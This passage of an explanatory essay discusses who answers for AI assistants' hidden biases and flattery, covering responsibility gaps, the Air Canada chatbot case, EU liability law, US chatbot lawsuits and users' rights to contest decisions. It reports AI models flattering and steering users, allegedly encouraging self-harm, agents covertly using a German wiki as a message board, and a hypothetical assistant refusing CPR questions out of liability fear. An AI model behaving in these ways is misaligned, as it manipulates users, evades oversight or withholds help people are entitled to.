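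That depends on what the company knew. Suppose its engineers run their 400 requests, see partner hotels at the top too often, notice that revenue is up and change nothing. Nobody planned the bias, but the company is now knowingly taking money for advice that it lets her believe is impartial, much as the concierge does. A company that suspects a bias and avoids testing for it so that it can keep saying it doesn't know is hardly better. But a company that tested carefully and missed the bias is in the position of the honest concierge, provided it told users that such biases were possible.

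Opacity makes the traveller's position worse regardless of the quality of the advice. A bribed concierge knows about the bribe, but a company can profit for months from a bias in its trained assistant without knowing about it. The traveller can't tell that company from one that deliberately ignores the bias.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Calling the biased assistant manipulative would bring it closer to the bribed concierge. Manipulation usually suggests a purpose. The concierge manipulates the traveller if he talks up the river view so that she won't ask about other hotels. If manipulation requires an intention, an assistant can't do this unless someone set it up to or it has intentions of its own. Gabriel and colleagues seem to use the word more loosely. Their first kind of misalignment covers assistants that manipulate users to serve the assistant's own goals, although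 they don't attribute desires to assistants.

Something like deception can exist without a deceiver. A bee orchid's flower resembles a female bee, and males that try to mate with it may carry its pollen away. The orchid intends nothing, but the resemblance evolved because flowers that fooled more bees left more seed. Training can shape an assistant's answers in the same way. If flattery made users more likely to press the thumbs-up button, and the button fed into the reward, then GPT-4o became more flattering because flattery worked on people.

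If an assistant picked up a preference for famous hotels from travel articles, it would have that preference even if no traveller had ever followed its advice, so it is better to call the preference a bias. The useful test is whether training would have strengthened the behaviour if the behaviour had no effect on users. A developer could try to find out by retraining the model without the reward that depends on users' reactions and seeing whether the behaviour fades.

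Whether a user has been wronged is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame. If an assistant flatters her into a rash plan, she has lost some control over her decision, and Vaassen's concern about autonomy applies even if nobody intended that. To blame the company, she would also have to show, for example, that it chose a training reward that depended on pleasing users and could have foreseen the result. A GPT-4o user would have some evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen it, because its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before releasing the update.

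## Who answers for an assistant that nobody can explain

People can demand that somebody answer for a flattering or biased assistant without first settling who is to blame. Scholars call this accountability but disagree on what the word means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a reviewer who counted 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone.

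In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A restaurant is accountable in this sense to a health inspector, who can ask why the fridge was warm, reject the explanation and close the kitchen. OpenAI was less accountable to its users for the update that made GPT-4o flattering. It explained the update at length, but it chose which questions to answer, and users who found the explanation poor could do little except leave.

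Accountability differs from moral responsibility and from legal liability. People are morally responsible for an act when they deserve praise or blame for it. A concierge who takes a bribe deserves blame even if nobody ever calls him to account. People are legally liable for an act when the law makes them pay for it or put it right. In many countries, the owner of a dog has to pay when it bites someone, even if she was careful. A government minister may be accountable to parliament for a blunder by officials she has never met, and have to explain it, without owing anyone money.

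Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, describes a common view that they can't. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks people can be accountable for harm that a subordinate, a pet or a machine caused, even when they aren't responsible for it.

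### What the company has to explain

Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor to explain its own conduct, and the actor here is the company. If a court asks why the assistant ranked a partner hotel first, the company may not know what in the weights produced the ranking. It can still answer Kroll's questions about its aims and tests, and it can tell the court who decided to release the assistant.

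In October 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' behavior, but people could still ask how it had supervised those agents.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines nevertheless leave some harms for which nobody is responsible. He called this the responsibility gap. His argument goes roughly like this:

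1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. We can blame the maker for a faulty machine and the operator for misusing a sound one.
3. A learning machine acts on rules that its maker did not write and that may change while it is in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
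4. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, neither of them is responsible, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible anyway.

He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

His third premise only partly fits commercial assistants. He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use, whereas an assistant's weights normally stay the same until the company updates them. The company can therefore test a version before selling it and estimate how often its replies will favour a partner hotel, even though it can't predict each reply.

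The first premise requires too much control. A firm that stores fireworks in the basement of a block of flats can't predict when they will catch fire or who will be at home, but people would still blame it because it could foresee a fire. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't have known which user GPT-4o would encourage in a rash plan, but its staff's earlier discussions suggest it could have foreseen that the model would flatter users.

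Some of the gap survives these objections. A company may test carefully, warn its users and still miss a harmful tendency. The poor results on the hardest models in *AuditBench* suggest this could easily happen. Nobody would deserve blame for the resulting harm. The same is true when a medicine has a side effect too rare for any reasonable trial to detect, so this part of the gap is older than AI.

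### Many hands

In 1996 Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, which she called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, and nobody answers for it even if several were at fault. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators found software errors, weak testing and misleading error messages, and no single person's mistake accounted for the injuries.

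Several parties also shape what an assistant does. Suppose a travel site builds its hotel assistant on another company's model. The developer trained the model, and the travel site, as deployer, wrote the system prompt and supplied the hotel search. A user asked for a place her elderly aunt could reach without stairs, and the assistant booked a third-floor room in a hotel with no lift, which her aunt can't reach. The developer can reasonably point out that it sells a general model and that the site should have tested it on hotels. The site can reasonably reply that it has never seen the training data. Both can also fairly say that the user should have read the hotel's own page.

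The developer has many hands of its own. Engineers, testers and managers all had a part in the release of the flattering GPT-4o.

Lechterman reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think software itself can be accountable without being responsible, because people can modify or delete it. Withdrawing a faulty assistant protects later users, but it doesn't compensate anyone the assistant has already harmed. The assistant also can't give an account of its conduct that a court could rely on.

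Matthias describes harm for which nobody may be at fault, while Nissenbaum describes harm for which too many people may be. Lawmakers can deal with much of the problem Nissenbaum describes by deciding in advance who pays. She recommended strict liability for software, under which the producer pays for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless.

### Paying without explaining

Strict liability also makes it possible to hold a company to account for what it can't explain. A court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without knowing why the dog bit, and employers pay for their employees' negligence although nobody can read an employee's mind. A forum can impose a consequence without knowing why something happened, as long as it can establish what happened and who has to answer for it.

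If somebody has to bear a loss that was nobody's fault, the company is a fairer choice than the injured user. The company chose to sell the assistant and earns money from it. It can also run more tests, buy insurance and spread the cost over millions of subscriptions, and the user can do none of this. Matthias would object that liability is unfair to a company that could not have predicted the harm, but a company can be liable without being to blame.

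A harder objection to answer is that accountability is also supposed to teach organisations something. Cranefield and Oren quote Bovens, who writes that the threat of sanctions pushes people to find more intelligent ways of organising their work. A company that pays for harm it can't explain has a reason to fund research into explanation, but it also has a reason to do something cruder, such as having its assistant refuse every question on the subject. Cranefield and Oren cite evidence that people who expect to answer for their decisions become warier of change and take fewer risks. A company whose assistant won't explain CPR because somebody might sue reduces its own risk by increasing the danger to the person who needs CPR.

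### An airline's chatbot

A Canadian small-claims case shows how little a tribunal may need to know about the software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return flight for $845.38, then applied for a refund well within the limit. Air Canada refused. Under the policy on a page of its website that the chatbot had linked to, nobody could claim the fare after travelling.

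In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

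Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to be accurate, the information was misleading, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline argued that the correct rule was on its site, but it didn't explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was $812.02. (He seems to have added up the fares wrongly. They come to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, so Moffatt probably got ten dollars too little.)

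Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may have been scripted. Rivers didn't need to know, because the airline owed the customer a duty of care either way, and he held gaps in the airline's evidence against the airline.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easier than the Lisbon traveller's. Air Canada's own page showed that the chatbot was wrong, Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and anyone could work out the loss from the fares. The Lisbon traveller has no page that lists the hotel her assistant should have recommended.

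### The European directive

Injuries are harder to prove than overpriced tickets, which is partly why the European Union has rewritten its rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026). Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that this includes cloud software, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers.

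Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Opacity makes both the defect and the causal link harder to prove, and the directive has a separate remedy for each kind of opacity.

Suppose an assistant tells a man that he can safely take two medicines together, and he ends up in hospital. He sues the company that made it, and shows the court the conversation and his medical records, which make his claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on medical questions, in a form that people can easily understand. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes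 that the assistant was defective, which discourages the company from hiding evidence.

If the company hands over everything and nobody can find the reason for the answer in it, the man can ask the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both. He has to show that technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for him, and that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may try to rebut the presumption, but it can't explain the weights any better than he can, so the opacity works against the company that chose to sell the product.

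The claimant still has to show that a defect is likely, and he could do that by having an expert repeat his question many times. If the same version of the assistant gave the dangerous answer 60 times out of 200, few judges would consider the original answer a fluke. The expert would need access to that version, which the company may have withdrawn by then, so the claimant's case may depend on whether the court orders the company to provide it.

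The company has a defence against liability if it proves that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. Showing that it didn't know about the defect or couldn't explain it is not enough. A dangerous answer that appears in 60 replies out of 200 is easy to discover. Even a rare one can be found, because asking an assistant a question costs very little. If the answer turned up once in 10,000 replies, a test with 1,000 questions would miss it about nine times in ten, but one with 30,000 questions would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. The defence is more plausible for a fault that only an unusual combination of circumstances triggers. It also seems that the defect must remain undiscoverable while the company can still update the product, so the company would have to keep up with new testing methods. Member states may abolish the defence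 for certain products, under conditions.

A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, but it may argue that bad advice isn't a defect in a product. Legal 500's lawyers note that information, such as the content of an e-book, falls outside the directive. An assistant's reply is information, but software generated it, and courts will have to decide which of these matters more. They may also have to decide when a retrained assistant counts as a new product, because the old directive of 1985 still governs products that were on the market before the new one applies, and ChatGPT has been available in Europe since 2022.

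The directive won't help the traveller in any case. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not overpaying for a hotel. She would need a claim under contract or consumer law instead.

### From directive to national law

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, and they have moved at different speeds. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German parliament went further than the government's draft by letting courts also order third parties, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence.

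In Germany, someone who sues a travel site could ask the court for evidence from the company that trained the model, which could help with the problem of many hands. But third parties may withhold their own trade secrets, and the court won't presume a defect because a third party fails to provide evidence. A developer that isn't a defendant can therefore probably keep the details of its training secret.

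Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Ireland's government promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, and has to rely on the older national law or sue the state for the delay.

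Britain, outside the EU, is considering a similar change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

### The American lawsuits

In the United States, people are testing whether ordinary product liability law covers chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year, and she partly blamed the chatbot.

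In May 2025, the judge allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to go ahead, without deciding whether they should succeed. Lawyers read the ruling differently. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, it left open whether the chatbot was a "product". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same ruling, but reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, not ideas or expression.

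In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports. The Florida court never decided whether the chatbot was defective. Google and Character.AI also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

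Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life. His parents, Matt and Maria, brought a case against OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies this. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's answer to the court, which attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's claim that the use was "unforeseeable" is Matthias's argument made in court, and its claim of misuse places at least some of the responsibility on another of the many hands, the user.

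The case is still in progress. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review, and the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion that led to the order discussed eight cases, five of which concerned deaths. When Mondaq's article appeared early in the year, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death.

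*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to join the group. The same day, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, as Florida had done in June. They mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

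These plaintiffs are suing over what people at OpenAI did, such as releasing ChatGPT without enough testing, so they don't need to explain the model's weights. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the suit over Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026 after GPT-4o had allegedly drawn up a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine. Her parents' lawyers cite OpenAI's own behaviour document, the Model Spec, which forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one for medical advice. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model.

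By this argument, a published document is useful even if readers can't rely on it to predict how the assistant will behave, because it records what the company thought worth forbidding. A company might respond by writing vaguer documents, as Chan feared it would if outsiders scored its compliance.

Causation may be harder to prove than the defect. To win, the Raines will probably have to show that Adam's death was caused partly by what ChatGPT wrote and not only by troubles he already had. Even a complete explanation of the model wouldn't settle that, because it wouldn't show how the messages affected him.

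### What liability leaves out

Courts act on harm that somebody has noticed and thinks worth a lawsuit. Suppose an assistant's bias towards partner hotels costs each of 100,000 travellers 20 euros. Together they lose two million euros, but no single traveller would sue over 20, and most don't know they have lost anything. A collective action could make the claims worth bringing, but someone would still have to notice the bias. The threat of liability therefore gives a company much more reason to look for dangerous medical advice than for this kind of bias, even if the bias is far more common.

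Some wrongs also cause no damage that a court would recognise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a flattering chatbot made people less willing to apologise, but they had no medically recognised injury. The people they had quarrelled with were also worse off, though they had never used the chatbot.

A settlement usually brings money but no findings. The money may be what a grieving family needs, but other users learn little from the settlement. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that the public may expect after a failure: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victims, and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. Courts are best at compensation. Inherent opacity matters most for the guarantee, because it is hard to promise that a failure won't recur without knowing why it happened. An airline can quickly correct a sentence about bereavement fares, but OpenAI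 couldn't keep the goblins out of its next model.

Paying does not settle the moral question either. If a company's carelessness caused a death, the family may want the company to admit it, but strict liability lets the company pay without addressing whether it was careless. If nobody was careless, Matthias is right that the family will have no one to blame.

### Incidents nobody reports

A forum can't ask about an event it doesn't know about. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had been using a German programming wiki as a message board without permission. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed this only after the Reuters report appeared. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them,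 but didn't disclose when it had found out.

This was secrecy, not inherent opacity, because a company can report that something happened before it understands why. In its defence, OpenAI said the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It promised to publish a framework within weeks for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against people's intentions, whether during training, in testing or after release. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers further disclosures by the company.

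The framework would be voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that this has its limits. He wants lawmakers to extend existing transparency laws, because none that American legislators have passed so far would have covered these events. The EU's AI Act is stricter, and requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two, though to the EU's AI Office and not to users. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when.

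After the break-in at Hugging Face, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, wrote that the company had refused to answer. In Bovens's terms, they could ask the question, but OpenAI faced no consequence for not answering.

OpenAI did let outsiders examine the break-in itself, but on its own terms. It brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They had a few days at its offices and could look only at roughly the week of the attack, which left out a separate, longer compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for their next visit, so they have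 to weigh how hard to press it.

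## How users can contest an assistant's goals

Ordinary users have fewer ways to contest an assistant's goals than members of Congress, who can write to OpenAI and whose letters newspapers report on if the company doesn't answer. Contesting something means objecting to it in a way that might change it. For that, the user has to notice something to object to, somebody has to have a duty to listen, and somebody needs the power to change it. A diner billed for wine she didn't order can contest it because she can read the bill, the waiter has to listen to her, and the restaurant can take the wine off.

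Users may want to contest an answer, a decision or a goal. An answer is one reply, such as a list of three hotels in Lisbon. A decision settles something for a person, such as whether she gets a bank loan. A goal is what an assistant's answers and decisions tend towards across many situations.

A single answer is the easiest thing to contest. If a traveller tells an assistant that the first hotel it suggested is too expensive, she gets a new list in seconds. But assistants often give in to users who are wrong, so the new list doesn't show that her objection was sound, and the next traveller will probably get the old one. Contesting a decision can also fix only one case. A bank manager who overturns an assistant's refusal of a loan helps that applicant but doesn't change whatever caused the refusal, perhaps a tendency to turn down people from certain postcodes. To contest that tendency, somebody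 has to see more than one case and reach the people who write the assistant's system prompt or train it.

### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Under Article 22, people generally don't have to accept a decision made without human involvement if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, but in those two cases the company must still let the person state their view, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

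Lenders could try to get round the rules on automated decisions by arguing that a credit agency only supplies a score and that the lender decides. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a bad risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the credit agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that made her look very creditworthy, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that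 the agency hadn't explained enough, but the agency gave her no more information, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to explain to her. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling in her favor.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could follow. A complex formula or a list of every step would not be enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade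 secret has to show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The Court addresses secrecy by letting an official look at the withheld information, but it doesn't treat disclosure of the formula as a remedy for opacity. Giving an applicant a model's 550 billion weights would not help them.

### Explaining a loan without reading the weights

Suppose a bank lets a language-model assistant decide on small loans, and the assistant refuses an applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month. The bank can resubmit her application with only the income changed. Because the assistant's replies vary, the bank would need to submit each version many times, say 100. If the assistant refuses 95 times at 2,000 euros, 40 times at 2,400 and 5 times at 2,800, the bank can tell her roughly what income she would have needed. These figures are invented, but anyone with access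 to the system could get real ones by running this test, without understanding the model.

The same exercise could give her better grounds for contesting the refusal than any explanation. If the assistant refused 55 out of 100 applications identical to hers, she was almost as likely to be approved as refused.

This method tests only the details the clerk thinks to change. If the clerk never changes the applicant's address, nobody learns whether it mattered. If a court reads "the procedure and principles actually applied" strictly, the method also falls short of that standard. A list of results shows only how the outcome varies, and the assistant's own account of its principles may be as unreliable as Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59. CK's case involved a scoring formula, so the judgment does not settle what a lender owes an applicant when nobody can state the principles. A court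 that insisted on them could in effect stop banks from leaving such decisions to language models, which may be the right result for loans.

### The AI Act's explanation and its start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to DATUREX's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it applies when someone bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on an AI system's output, and it covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The trade association Leaseurope notes that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The person affected can ask what part the system played. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human made the final decision. A bank that bases a credit decision on a model's output has to answer even if another company trained the model.

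The start date of this right is less clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending text, in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the main rules for listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but doesn't mention Article 86. On paper, therefore, the right has applied since August.

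In practice, Article 86 probably applies to almost nothing yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts the operators of high-risk systems on the market before the new date, unless somebody significantly changes the design afterwards. A bank that keeps its 2026 loan system largely as it is might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to give one under the GDPR. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

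Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that this duty applies to any product that talks to users, whether or not it is high-risk. The notice helps people who might mistake a customer-service bot for a person, but it doesn't inform people who knowingly use ChatGPT about the assistant's tendencies.

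| Right | Assistant that refuses a loan | Assistant that ranks hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and a chance to contest (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes, if no person had a real part in the decision | Almost certainly not |
| Explanation of the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes, on the same condition | Almost certainly not |
| Explanation of the system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Yes in principle, but hardly before December 2027 | No, ranking hotels is not a high-risk use |
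| Notice that it is a machine (AI Act, Article 50) | Yes, if the applicant talks to it | Yes |

### Steering without a decision

The hotel list doesn't meet these tests because the assistant decides nothing about the traveller and little is at stake. Lawmakers had good reason to set this limit, since a company with hundreds of millions of users would need a huge number of reviewers if every recommendation carried a right to human review.

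But the line also excludes some important influence. Someone might talk to an assistant every evening for a year about whether to leave her husband. If it flatters her, or tends to side with whoever is typing, it may affect her life more than a bank would by refusing her a loan. The GDPR gives her no right to contest that influence, because she made the decision herself.

Consumer law comes closer to the traveller's complaint. EU rules forbid traders from hiding that someone has paid for a higher place in search results, although courts may have to decide whether an assistant's reply counts as search results. In the United States, Loring (2026) warns companies in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues* that the Federal Trade Commission may act if a chatbot misleads users or leaves out important information about its incentives. Both approaches work best against concealed payments, and there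 is no payment to disclose if the assistant favours a hotel chain because it was trained on thousands of admiring travel articles.

Companies may also be slow to look for steering that increases their sales, because they seldom investigate an unexplained rise. Loring cites a Bloomberg report that shoppers who used the chatbot at the department store Macy's spent 400 per cent more than other shoppers. The chatbot may not have caused all of the difference, since people who are about to buy something are more likely to ask for help.

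Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office supervises assistants whose maker also trained the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can act on a complaint, and it has the power to order a company to explain a system and provide access to it, inspect the company's offices and question its staff. This gives it access to far more information than a user could obtain alone. However, the AI Office can choose not to act, and the Act it enforces has no general rule that an assistant must serve its user impartially. The Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but paying more for a room in Lisbon wouldn't count as significant harm.

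### Washington's chatbot law

Some American states have begun to regulate how chatbots treat people in conversation. Washington's governor signed one such law, HB 2225, on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (BillTrack50). It covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human at the start and at least every three hours after that, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

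The law's rules for minors come closest to restricting an assistant's goals. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* lists some of the techniques that the law prohibits, such as discouraging a child from taking a break, encouraging the child to keep things from adults, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. A parent can recognise each of these behaviours in a transcript, and doesn't have to show whether it came from the system prompt, the reward signal or romantic novels in the training data.

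Users can also sue over violations without waiting for an official to act. Lawyers disagree about what users can win. Fisher Phillips writes that operators face statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a claimant gets without proving a loss. LexBlog reports that the Washington law has none, unlike a similar bill in Oregon. An article on Mondaq lists injunctions and actual damages, which a court can increase up to threefold, subject to a cap of $25,000. If LexBlog is right, a family whose child lost only time to a chatbot may be able to claim little money.

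An injunction is a more interesting remedy here than damages, because it requires the company to change the assistant's behaviour for other users too. A company that pays damages can leave the assistant as it was. To comply with an injunction, the company might retrain the model, add an instruction or block certain replies, and the judge doesn't need to understand which it did. The change might not last, however, as OpenAI found with its models' mentions of goblins.

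None of this helps the traveller much. According to another article on Mondaq, the law exempts bots that serve only a business's operational purposes, so a travel site's booking assistant is probably exempt. It is less clear whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion, since people use it both to plan holidays and to talk about their loneliness. For adults, the law is mostly about disclosure in any case.

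### Complaining to the company

Most users who dislike an assistant's behaviour will never go to court. Their quickest option is to press the thumbs-down button, which requires no knowledge of how the model works and may have some effect because companies can use ratings in training. But a rating conveys very little of what the user thinks. If the traveller marks down the list of hotels, she might think the hotels are too expensive, find the reply too long or suspect a bias.

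Ratings can also strengthen the goal that a critical user objects to. Suppose 1,000 travellers see a partner hotel at the top of their list. Thirty suspect a bias and press thumbs-down, while 300 like the hotel and press thumbs-up. If the company trains on these ratings, the model learns to put partner hotels first, even though the 300 were only judging the hotel. GPT-4o's flattery probably grew in a similar way, as users gave a thumbs-up to answers that pleased them.

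Users can convey more information by complaining publicly. The people who posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery gave reasons and saw that others had the same experience, and they didn't need to know anything about reward signals. They embarrassed OpenAI into withdrawing the update within days, although it had no duty to answer them.

The users who complain most also don't necessarily speak for the rest. OpenAI yielded just as promptly to the users who later wanted GPT-4o back. Responding to the loudest complaints gives no more say to users who never post, or to people who are affected by an assistant they don't use, such as the owner of the independent hotel across the road.

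### Settings, instructions and other assistants

A user can try to change an assistant for herself without persuading the company to change it for everyone. Many assistants let her choose a personality or write standing instructions. She might ask for blunt criticism of her drafts, for example. Such instructions often work, at least for tone and format.

However, Neumann and colleagues point out that the settings available to users rank lowest, below instructions from the platform and the developer that users can't inspect or change. If the system prompt includes an instruction to favour partner hotels and the traveller tells the assistant not to, the assistant should follow the system prompt, and it might not tell her. Of the people Neumann and colleagues surveyed, 14 per cent wanted the assistant to adapt to them automatically. Automatic adaptation gives users even less say, because the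 software infers what they want from how they behave, much as training on ratings does.

Instructions are also weak against a trained goal that the user hasn't noticed. The traveller could write "never favour partner hotels", but the assistant may not represent its bias in those terms, and it may assure her that it doesn't favour them. She would do better to leave fewer decisions to the assistant. If she asks for every hotel under 120 euros within a kilometre of the river, sorted by price, she can check the list against a map or a booking site. This works whatever goals the assistant has learned, but she then has to make the choice she had hoped to delegate.

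A user can also switch to another assistant. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of response exit, and distinguished it from voice, which means staying and complaining. Exit is easy with assistants, since several companies offer free ones, and it puts pressure on a company even if it ignores complaints. But it works poorly against hidden tendencies, because the user has to know about a bias to leave over it, and has to know that another assistant is better to choose a replacement. The company she leaves sees only a cancelled subscription and has to guess the reason.

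A user has more control if she runs an open-weight model herself. She writes the system prompt, so nobody else can hide instructions in it, and nobody else can update the model. She can also retrain it. The researchers who made a small model mention goblins needed only examples of the behaviour they wanted, and someone could use the same method to stop a model from favouring a hotel chain. The user can change the trained goal this way without understanding the weights, but she needs money, a good deal of skill and a way to test for side effects. If she fails, nobody has to respond to her complaint. A consumer organisation could do the work once and share the result with its members, which seems more realistic than expecting travellers to do it.

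### Public input into the rules

Users might also help write the behaviour documents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. Anthropic then trained a small experimental model on the result. The public's principles and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. Anthropic didn't put the public's version into its product, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024 it said it had adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

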